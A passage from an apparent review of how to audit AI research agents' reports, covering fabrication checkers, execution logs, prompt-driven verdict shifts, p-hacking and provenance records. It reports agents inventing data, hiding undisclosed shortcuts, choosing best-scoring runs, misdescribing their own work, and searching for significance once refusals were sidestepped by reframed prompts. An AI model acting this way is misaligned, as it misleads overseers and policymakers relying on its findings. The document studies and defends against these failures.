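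The finding that no APE paper was free of errors is less striking. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the files behind 4,452 published economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%). Policymakers learn much more from how severe an error is than from whether one exists.

A tournament win does not establish that a paper is correct, because the judge only compares two manuscripts and can pick one whose main result is wrong. If the verifier's findings are right, every AI paper it checked that had beaten a published one contained at least one error.

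The lab warns in a disclaimer, quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026), that the papers have not been peer-reviewed and "should not be used for evidence-based policy making". But a deep research agent looking for evidence on tobacco taxes could miss the disclaimer and adopt a false conclusion from one of these papers, much as agents did with planted documents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

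## Fabricated results: what code and execution logs reveal that the report does not

Reviewers can't look up a report's results in a catalogue as they can its references. Suppose an agent writes that a training scheme raised employment by 4.2 percentage points. A reader who has only the report can check whether the figure is plausible and whether the tables match the text, but an invented figure can pass both checks. The code and execution log can reveal that it was invented. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from machine learning, where agents already write whole papers.

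### What logs and code add to the paper

In a talk covered by the journal Science on 6 May 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that two AI research systems had made up data and had run experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. This account comes from the opening of the Science story, carried by Library Learning Space (2026). The two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the study behind the talk.

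The researchers looked for four faults. An agent may choose easy datasets to test its method on (inappropriate benchmark selection), let the method learn from data reserved for the final test (data leakage), report whichever measure of success looks best (metric misuse), or try many versions and report the one with the best test score (post-hoc selection bias, which is closely related to p-hacking).

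The researchers invented a puzzle for the agents so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The agents had to build a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. To detect leakage, the researchers randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers. A program without access to those answers could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively.

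In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and in three of those runs it reported a perfect score. It didn't disclose the change in some of its papers. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs, the logged reason for making up data was faster training or prototyping. Neither system trained on the test data.

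NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The preprint supports a milder reading, in which the agents took shortcuts and left them out of the paper, which would still mislead a reader. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told Science that the core findings were "worth taking seriously".

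To test for post-hoc selection, the researchers gave each system five finished experiments and let it choose which one to take forward. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A paper based on such a choice contains a number that came from real code, but its readers don't learn about the other four experiments.

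Luo and colleagues then measured how well an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. The judge assessed each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
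| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the judge was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The judge got both at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

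The 78% may overstate how well the method works. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted them. In the leakage cases, they also edited the logs to match the altered code, so the fault always left a trace. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fewer than half of reports have a given fault. If 10 reports in 100 had the fault, a judge with these overall rates would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound reports, so a person would have to read 35 sets of files to find the 8.

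### FabScore, step by step

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, uses a coding agent to check each claim in a paper separately. The agent first lists the claims, which are every numerical result in the tables and results section and the label of every figure. It then reads the code and any saved output for contradictions, and runs the relevant code if reading doesn't settle a claim. Finally, it assigns each claim one of six verdicts.

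One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method, defining success as reaching a goal within a set number of steps. The code generated that figure by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successes. The noise made the result look like a measurement. A rerun would have produced a similar figure, and only someone who read the code would have seen the problem.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers containing 6,978 claims. Ninety of the papers came from three automated systems: the original AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the lead author.

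| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved output or a new run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those the paper describes | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the output | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code | 28.8%, together with insufficient evidence |
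| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant files exist, but they don't settle the claim | See above |

If a claim fits several kinds of fabrication, it gets the label for the earliest step that went wrong, so one involving both false data and a false procedure is labeled as false data.

The three fabrication verdicts add up to 21.2% of claims, but they include more than invented numbers. About a quarter of the experiment fabrications were formulas the agent implemented wrongly, which most people would call bugs. Mock data, simulated or hardcoded values, and numbers that conflict with the output account for roughly 11% of claims. In most of the result fabrications, the correct number was already in the saved output. One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file recorded 2.2.

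Of the accepted conference papers, 59% contained at least one fabrication, compared with 81% of the rejected ones. The agent found that about 12% of the claims in accepted papers were fabricated, compared with 54% in rejected papers. But it could not verify or refute 68% of the accepted papers' claims, so their low rate partly reflects missing evidence.

Reviewers who read only the text miss most of these fabrications. FabScore found 1,027 in the conference's papers, and the AI reviewers had raised concerns about 14% of them, mostly because a paper contradicted itself. A specialised detector may do better. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a program that looks for mismatches between a table's wording and its numbers, and reports high detection rates with few false alarms. The program can help auditors choose which papers to examine first, but it can't establish where a number came from.

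### What 98.6% precision leaves out

Six AI researchers checked the fabrications that FabScore flagged in 30 of the papers, with two examining each one. They confirmed 142 of the 144 it had flagged using Claude Code, a precision of 98.6%. An auditor therefore has good reason to confront the author when FabScore flags a result.

Precision is the share of a checker's accusations that are correct, so a checker that made one correct accusation and missed a thousand fabrications would have 100% precision. Recall is the share of all real fabrications that a checker finds. Chen and colleagues did not measure the tool's recall because someone would have had to find every fabrication by hand.

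The paper's own data suggest that FabScore missed many fabrications when run with Claude Code. Running it on the same 30 papers with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 337 accusations, of which the experts confirmed 270. The papers therefore contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found 142, or at most about 53%. This ceiling is rough because the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. Codex's precision was lower, at 80%, but an auditor who worries most about missed cases might still prefer it and reject the false accusations by hand.

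A paper can also pass FabScore and still have other serious problems. FabScore verified 98% of the claims in 30 FARS papers and found fabrications in three of the papers. But *FARS* reports that human reviewers who received the code, logs and raw outputs for 140 FARS papers flagged integrity problems in 39 of them (28%). The reviewers checked for more kinds of faults than FabScore does, including invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments.

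### The code audits at Agents4Science

Agents4Science received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that about 56% of the submissions cited at least one reference that an automated search could not find. The organisers also had a coding agent audit the submitted code, and the audit results are available beside the reviews on Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page.

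Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on a search for new catalysts found that the program returned three ready-made candidates whenever it had no access key for GPT-4. The paper claimed that GPT-4 had generated more than 250 candidates. The authors may have run the program with a key and kept the three candidates for testing, and a log of the calls to GPT-4 would show whether they ran it that way. But the audit also found that the program used random values where it should have calculated each candidate's stability, which running it with a key would not justify.

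Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on another submission rated it high risk because the authors had stored all their results on an outside website and had not supplied the scripts that turned raw output into the reported percentages. The auditor thought the code matched the paper and had probably produced the results. A high-risk rating can therefore mean that nobody could check a paper, which is much less serious than a finding of fabrication.

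The same audit contains a serious error. It lists the code's calls to GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini as a critical fault on the grounds that these models do not exist. They did exist, and the conference was using GPT-5 as one of its reviewers. The auditor, Claude Code, had apparently relied on outdated training data. Another audit, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024), is dated before the conference year. A person has to check such findings before anyone acts on them.

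### Failures that a rerun can miss

DREAMS is a system of agents that runs simulations of materials. *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a University of Michigan paper by the system's developers, lists the ways an early version produced false numbers. Each has an obvious equivalent in policy work, although the examples in the table are made up.

| Failure in DREAMS | What it might look like in a policy report |
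|---|---|
| Invented final result | The report gives a poverty rate that no command calculated |
| Invented input for a later step | The agent makes up an inflation rate, and a real program uses it to adjust incomes |
| Calculation without a tool | The agent adds up regional totals in its own text and gets the sum wrong |
| Ignored tool output | The program finds no clear effect, and the report claims one |
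| Outdated result | The agent deletes duplicate records but keeps the average it calculated before |

Rerunning the code won't reveal that the inflation rate was invented, so a reviewer has to find out where each input came from. The developers now make the agents record each input's source as they work, and a judge model checks the record.

The developers tested that judge on 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes. Claude Fable 5, acting as the judge, approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved seven fakes and flagged eight legitimate cases. The developers wrote the cases themselves and used them to tune the judge, so it will probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar work.

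Models also claim to have run calculations they never ran. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a word search for such claims in models' stored answers. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that ten described runs that had not happened. A word search misses claims that are phrased unusually, so the test shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. An execution log makes these claims easy to check, because a calculation that ran leaves a command and an output.

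In other cases the code runs, but it does less than the paper describes. Lezhi Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, found agents that quietly shrank datasets or replaced a failed component with a function that looked up the answers. A reviewer who only checks that the program finishes and prints the reported number would miss both.

A report can give correct numbers and still misdescribe the work behind them. While *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) was being prepared with Claude Fable 5 in September 2026, the model presented accurate tables from the result files but misdescribed what one program was for and wrongly stated that part of the experiment did not exist. After the author noticed inconsistencies and checked the files, the model conceded, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Checking each number would have found nothing wrong. This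 is a single anecdote, but it involves a recent model.

### What carries over to survey and administrative data

Policy analysts mostly work with surveys and administrative data, the records agencies keep while running programmes, such as tax returns and benefit claims. Several of the faults should occur with these data too, because they come from how agents write code and reports. An agent that can't open a survey file can generate mock responses, as the machine-learning agents did when datasets were missing. It can also type in a number by hand or report the best of ten estimates.

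The same checks can work on survey data. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for one submission found that one notebook and a set of survey files appeared to reproduce the reported statistics, and gave the submission the lowest risk rating. The survey's respondents were AI agents, as the authors disclosed. Rerunning the code can't show who answered a survey, so an auditor checking a survey of real people also needs evidence from the fieldwork that people did.

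A blog post, *Trust, but Clone the Repo*, applied similar checks to a paper on European regional statistics. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the paper. Four of the eleven regions it singled out had the wrong names. The text described Budapest's region as poorly educated, although that region had the highest figure for higher education in the paper's own table. The method had flagged the regions correctly, but the errors arose in converting region codes to names, so a reviewer had to compare the codes with the official list to find them.

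It is also feasible to have agents reproduce social science studies. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the original data and a description of a study's methods, but not its code or results. The agents wrote their own code, and a program compared their tables with the published ones cell by cell. A ministry could check an agent's report this way even if the original code were lost.

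The detection rates are untested in policy analysis. None of these studies reports a separate rate for survey or administrative data, so nobody knows whether a judge with logs would catch 78% of faults there, or whether 98.6% of FabScore's flags would be correct. Data leakage has no close equivalent in a report that estimates an average or the effect of a policy. Policy work has other weak points, such as survey weights, missing answers and matching records between agencies. If an agent drops everyone who didn't state their income and discloses this, FabScore would probably mark the resulting average as verified, even if it is badly biased.

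Software is another obstacle, because many economists use Stata, a commercial statistics program. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on social science studies, found that Codex failed to complete 39% of tasks in Stata but only 10% in R, which is free. Stata needs a licence and access to files that the agent's protected environment may block. If the code fails for these reasons, an auditor should record the claim as one that nobody could check, not as a fabrication. Most policy analyses need far less computing time than training a model, which helps because long running times were one reason FabScore left claims unresolved.

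An auditor can also define fabrication before seeing the results, as *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) does for a task on predicting loan defaults. Under its rules, invented records, undisclosed outside data and unexplained scores far above a stated reference level all count as fabrication. A ministry could write similar rules into a contract, though an auditor who sees a surprisingly good result should check the files before calling it fabricated.

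### Long, incomplete and confidential logs

A full log is too long for anyone to read. FARS processed about 130 million tokens, or word fragments, for each paper. Agents process the same text many times, so the log is much shorter, but even 1% of that total would be about a million words. A reviewer can start from the few numbers that support the recommendation and trace each one to the command that produced it. A model can help with the search using a moderate number of tokens. In one DREAMS run, the judge used about 516,000 of the 5 million tokens, or 10%.

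Tracing the report's numbers back to the log won't find estimates that the agent ran but left out of the report. A reviewer can find those by having a program list every estimate in the log and comparing the list with the report.

Incomplete logs are a more serious problem. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not detect faults the logs didn't record. An agent's own summary of its work can also be as unreliable as the report. A log is better evidence if the software that runs the agent records every command and output and the agent can't edit the file. The reviewer can then rerun the code from the original data on a clean machine. If a headline number is missing from the log and the rerun doesn't produce it, the report shouldn't use that number.

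Confidentiality is hardest to protect with administrative data. An agent that prints a few rows to see what a file contains may copy names, incomes or diagnoses into the log. Logs can also contain passwords. FARS scans its files for these before saving each version, but such a scan wouldn't recognise a patient's record. Removing personal details by hand is slow and may delete lines an auditor needs.

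It is safer to have the auditor read the log and rerun the code inside the secure system that holds the data. Statistics agencies already let approved researchers work with confidential records this way. Any LLM judge would have to run inside the same system, because sending the log to a commercial model would also disclose the records. The public could then see the code, the summary tables and a signed statement of what the auditor checked. It is uncertain how well this would work, because reproduction studies of human research have also concentrated on open data. Brodeur et al. (2026), who reproduced studies in economics and political science, note that publicly available data are over-represented in their sample.

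## One dataset, opposite conclusions: how prompts change what agents report

An auditor who reruns an agent's code and reproduces every number in the report still has to decide whether the conclusion follows from those numbers. In one experiment, a different prompt reversed an agent's usual conclusion but barely changed its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex each test the same hypothesis on the same data twenty times per prompt.

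### The immigration experiment

The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier study, 73 teams of human researchers had tested it with the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The data came from five waves of the International Social Survey Programme between 1985 and 2016. Respondents said whether government should be responsible for jobs, health care, old-age support, unemployment support, housing and reducing income differences. Other files contained each country's immigrant stock (the share of residents born abroad), immigrant flow (new arrivals) and economic figures.

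Claude Code ran on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5, both since superseded. In each run, the agent worked without human intervention. It wrote a plan before doing any analysis, then wrote and ran the code and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable. The instructions mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made "lack of support" more likely.

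With the plain prompt, the agents' methods varied at least as much as people's. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, or about 53 per run, and Codex produced 359, or 18 per run. A random sample of 20 human teams produced 342. Codex almost always used linear regression, while Claude Code often fitted logistic models as well. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but the agents rarely did. No agent's model matched any human model on all 174 coded choices. Some of the mismatches may be coding errors, because a program coded the agents' choices by searching their files for patterns.

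The answers varied much less than the methods. Most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, including 59% of the human teams', 77% of Claude Code's and 61% of Codex's. In two of 20 runs, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Codex reached that conclusion in three runs, as did eight of the 72 human teams.

### Same estimates, different verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". They did not ask for false numbers. The standard instructions also included "Do not tune results", so the agents apparently had to reconcile conflicting requests.

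| | Claude Code, plain prompt | Claude Code, confirmatory prompt | Codex, plain prompt | Codex, confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs with a verdict of support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's share of support verdicts rose from 10% to 90%. Its share of significantly negative estimates rose by seven percentage points, which could be due to chance. Even if that rise is real, about three-quarters of its estimates still didn't show the effect it reported. Codex's verdicts changed little, but its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the prompt didn't steer Codex, although the user would have wanted fewer of these contrary results.

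Claude Code did change its methods. Linear regression fell from 60% of its models to 22%, and controls for the type of welfare state fell from 65% to 25%. But the estimates stayed roughly the same, so the verdict changed mostly because the agent interpreted them differently.

*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, treats the decision rule, which sets out which results would count as support, as a separate step between the analysis and the verdict. Of Claude Code's 20 plans, 11 contained a decision rule with the plain prompt (the later paper also gives the figure as 12), and eight did with the confirmatory prompt. Among runs without a rule, support verdicts rose from two of nine with the plain prompt to at least ten of 12 with the confirmatory prompt.

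Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to missing rules, but their counts suggest that having a rule didn't prevent it. Eighteen runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the plain prompt. In one run, Claude Code stated a new rule after seeing that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the predicted direction.

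People's conclusions also follow only partly from their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

### How a verdict can change without a number changing

The invented results below show the effect of a one-point rise in a country's immigrant share on support for each policy, in standard deviations.

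| Policy | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.021 | 0.03 |
| Unemployment support | −0.015 | 0.04 |
| Reducing income differences | −0.012 | 0.18 |
| Housing | −0.009 | 0.27 |
| Old-age support | −0.006 | 0.41 |
| Health care | +0.004 | 0.62 |

If the plan requires at least four of the six effects to be negative with a p-value below 0.05, the hypothesis is not supported, because only two qualify. Without that rule, an agent can accurately report that five of the six effects are negative and that both significant ones point in the predicted direction, then conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis. Rerunning the code would return the same six rows, and FabScore, a tool that compares a paper's numbers with its code, would verify all of them.

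The looser standards are much easier to meet by chance. If immigration had no effect and the six results were independent, at least five would be negative about 11% of the time, and at least one would be negative and significant about 14% of the time. Four or more would be negative and significant only about six times in a million. These rates would differ in a real survey because the same people answer all six questions, so the results aren't independent.

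A strict rule can also miss a real effect, especially in a small sample, so someone who knows the subject should set the rule. Setting it in advance ensures only that it doesn't depend on the results.

### Whether agents p-hack on request

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude and Codex would p-hack (try analyses until one reached statistical significance) when users pressed them to. They ran 640 sessions on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) write in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure. If the sessions were spread evenly, each combination of agent, dataset, framing and pressure had ten sessions.

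Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts. When users asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through different versions of the analysis, and their estimates grew. The increase was larger in studies whose design left the analyst more choices. A randomised trial, for example, usually leaves fewer choices than a comparison of countries, where an analyst has to decide which countries and controls to include.

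An agent's refusal of a blunt request is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a politer one. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that checked published studies. The agents were encouraged in their prompts to try other defensible approaches and choose the one closest to the original result. On findings that could not be reproduced, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. But across all findings, Claude Code's accuracy stayed at about 94% and Codex's rose from 62% to 74%, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

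Newer models also search for significance when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. The expected rate for a single test chosen in advance is 5%. The agents in the 640 sessions probably gave more stable results under ordinary prompts because their question was already fixed, while these agents could choose what to report.

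### When a stated belief matters

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Both agents' average estimates barely changed. Support verdicts rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could be due to chance.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect on the same question. They gave Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times the human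 gap, so their opposing reports also looked more certain.

The two groups' estimates were nearly identical in the first round and moved apart as the agents saw results and decided what to try next. Two agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report.

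The design of the experiments may explain why their results differ. Miao and colleagues compared opposing beliefs and looked at the one estimate each agent chose, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the estimates in a run. Alizadeh's agents also had to write a plan before analyzing the data, which may have limited how much they could adjust the analysis in response to its results. The models differed too, so this explanation is tentative.

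Most of the individual analyses passed review. Across this question and three others, 137 of 160 passed an AI review for major errors in method. Of the 40 given to human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training, 31 were each passed by at least two of three reviewers, who didn't know that an agent had written them. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, so a pass is not strong proof of quality. They also saw only the chosen analysis, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't tell from it that the agent had tried 99 others.

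### Four explanations for each result

An agent can also choose the hypothesis after seeing the result. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* describes a study in which two finance professors, Mihail Velikov and Robert Novy-Marx, searched company accounts for signals that predict which shares will do well. They tested more than 30,000 candidates, compared them with 200 published signals, and kept 95 new ones.

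For each signal, the professors had Claude Opus 4.1 write four papers, each explaining the same result with a different hypothesis and theory. This produced 380 complete papers in about 12 hours. The professors mined the data and designed the pipeline, and the model supplied the names, explanations and text.

Each paper presents a hypothesis, a test and a result that fits, but reading all four shows that the result fitted whatever hypothesis the model wrote, so it doesn't support one over another. Checking the signal on new data would show whether it still predicts returns, but not why. In policy work, the remedy often depends on the explanation. If school attendance falls in one district, a report that attributes the fall to bus fares would recommend different spending from one that attributes it to illness, even if both contain the same correct figures.

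### Fixing the decision rule beforehand

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. In the finance study, it would have forced the authors to choose one explanation per signal before the search. In the immigration experiment, none of the 11 plain-prompt runs with a decision rule ended in support, compared with two of the nine without one. Those numbers are too small to show that the rules caused the difference, and most of the confirmatory runs with a rule still ended in support.

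It would be safer if the organisation commissioning the report wrote the rule and a person or a short program applied it to the estimates. The rule also has to specify which estimates count, because Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it ran 53. None of these experiments compared runs with and without a fixed rule, so how well this works is untested.

Preregistration has less effect if users can try their prompts on the data first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for studies in which a language model generates or labels the data. Researchers would register their analysis for the next model to be released, because they can't adjust a prompt to suit the answers of a model that isn't available yet.

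### Disclosing the prompts

Readers of Claude Code's 18 favourable reports could not have known that the user had asked for support without seeing the prompt. Publishing prompts takes little effort, but so far it has only been proposed as a way to catch biased reports. A user could run ten prompts and publish the most innocent one, so an auditor should ask for the logs of every session on the question. The auditor also has to read the prompts with some suspicion, because the wording that got around the agents' refusals in the 640 sessions looked like good statistical practice.

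### Repeating the run

Repeated runs are the best-tested of these checks. In the simplest version, an auditor gives a fresh agent the same data and a neutral prompt, then compares the verdicts as well as the estimates. If neutral runs support a claim 10% of the time, as Claude Code's did, the chance that at least three of five would support it is just under 1%. A run in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so five would cost less than $10. Five runs are too few to detect a change as small as Codex's, from 15% to 25%.

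Miao and colleagues also developed a way to place one result among many possible analyses. They ran agents with favourable, hostile and neutral beliefs, logged every model and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. The m-value of a reported result is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below it, share at or above it)

A low m-value means that few defensible analyses give a result as extreme. One human analysis in the earlier immigration study found a strongly negative effect and had an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses (about 66) were at least as negative. Of all the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had reported typical results. Building the comparison set cost about $100.

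The m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses agents try, not whether it is right. In Alizadeh's experiment, agents rarely included Eastern Europe in their analyses, so a sound analysis that did include it might look extreme.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on random parts of the data to see whether it picks its analysis more often when the result looks good. Under their approach, the corrected p-value is

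p × (share of favourable subsamples in which the agent picks the analysis ÷ share of all subsamples in which it does)

A subsample is favourable if the analysis gives a p-value there no higher than the one the agent reported. If an agent picks the analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples but only 30% of all subsamples, the correction doubles a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%.

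They also tried the method on data from two published studies. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On the minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. The method assumes the user wrote the prompt before seeing any results. It corrects the p-value but not the wording of the conclusion.

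Running the same analysis with opposed instructions shows how much the prompt can change the conclusion, but an auditor who runs only a hostile prompt could reject a sound finding. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of invented results with four kinds of instruction, 30 times for each combination. When the data showed a clear effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, 97% of responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect. With a neutral prompt, none did. When the results came from a study too small to settle the question and the prompt asked for signs of significance, every response misstated the results, mostly by declaring too confidently that there was no effect. An LLM judge classified the responses, and the experiment used only one summary of each kind, so the percentages may not carry over to other data.

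### Judging the estimates without the text

An auditor can also give the original question and the table of estimates to someone who hasn't seen the report, and ask whether the data support the hypothesis. If that person thinks they don't but the agent reported that they do, the agent has to justify the difference. In the invented example, this reader would see two significant results out of six without the sentence that makes them sound decisive.

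None of these studies tested this check. The human reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment didn't know which belief an agent had received, but they judged its method, not whether its conclusion followed from the numbers. The second reader should get every estimate in the log, because a reader who sees only the estimates the agent chose to report may reach the same wrong conclusion.

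## Provenance records that link each claim to its evidence

Most of the checks described so far start from a finished report and work back to the evidence. An agent can save the link between each claim and its evidence while it works, so that an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct it later. Few systems do this. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers of autonomous research systems release code more often than evidence that anyone has verified the systems' claims.

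### What the W3C standard records and leaves out

The general standard for provenance records comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. Suppose a research agent is preparing a report for an employment ministry. It reads a published evaluation and writes, "The training scheme raised employment by 4.2 percentage points." A PROV record of that sentence might contain these items:

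| PROV term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects | The evaluation's PDF; the sentence in the report |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | Summarising the PDF, from 14:02 to 14:03 on 3 March |
| Agent | A person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened | The research agent; the ministry analyst who started it |

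The record also links these items. It shows that the summarising step used the PDF and produced the sentence, that the sentence derives from the PDF, and that the research agent acted on the analyst's behalf. An auditor can therefore find the right version of the evaluation and the right person to ask.

The PROV record doesn't show whether the evaluation supports the claim. The record would be the same whether the evaluation found a gain of 4.2 points among all participants, which would support the claim; found that gain only among people under 25, which would qualify it; or found that employment fell, which would contradict it. W3C doesn't specify when one thing counts as derived from another, so whoever writes the record decides.

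Execution logs often have the same gap. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more arithmetic operations and took 18% longer, yet its paper still claimed better efficiency. The system had the correct figures, but nothing marked them as contradicting the claim, and outside evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

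Developers can add the missing information, because PROV lets users define their own relations. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) pairs a PROV record with a graph of the argument, so an auditor can look up which passage supports a claim, which model version drafted it and who approved it. The data-analysis agent in *VeriGraph* (2026) builds a graph as it works, with links from raw data to calculated results, from results to simple claims, and from simple claims to broader ones. None of the three link types marks evidence that contradicts a claim.

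### Four measures of an auditable report

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, in which every link between two items has a label showing whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for the other. A supporting link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source backs the claim. The record includes an excerpt from each source, the time it was retrieved, and the name of the model behind each reasoning step. Four measures describe how easy the report is to audit.

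| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose support score is above a chosen threshold ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Pairs of conflicting sources that the report discloses ÷ all pairs of conflicting sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

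Soundness is close to the citation accuracy that DeepTRACE measures, but soundness uses a score and a threshold instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The invented report below has ten claims and twelve citations.

| Claim | Path to a source? | Support score of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regional unemployment is 8% | Yes | 0.95 |
| 2. The scheme enrolled 12,000 people last year | Yes | 0.97 |
| 3. It raised employment by 4.2 points | Yes | 0.91, 0.35 |
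| 4. The effect lasts at least two years | Yes | 0.42 |
| 5. Young people benefit most | Yes | 0.88, 0.76 |
| 6. Employers rate the training highly | Yes | 0.81, 0.62 |
| 7. A place costs €2,100 | Yes | 0.93 |
| 8. The scheme is cheaper than wage subsidies | Yes | 0.55, 0.30 |
| 9. Demand for places will grow | No | None |
| 10. A national scheme would pay for itself in three years | No | None |

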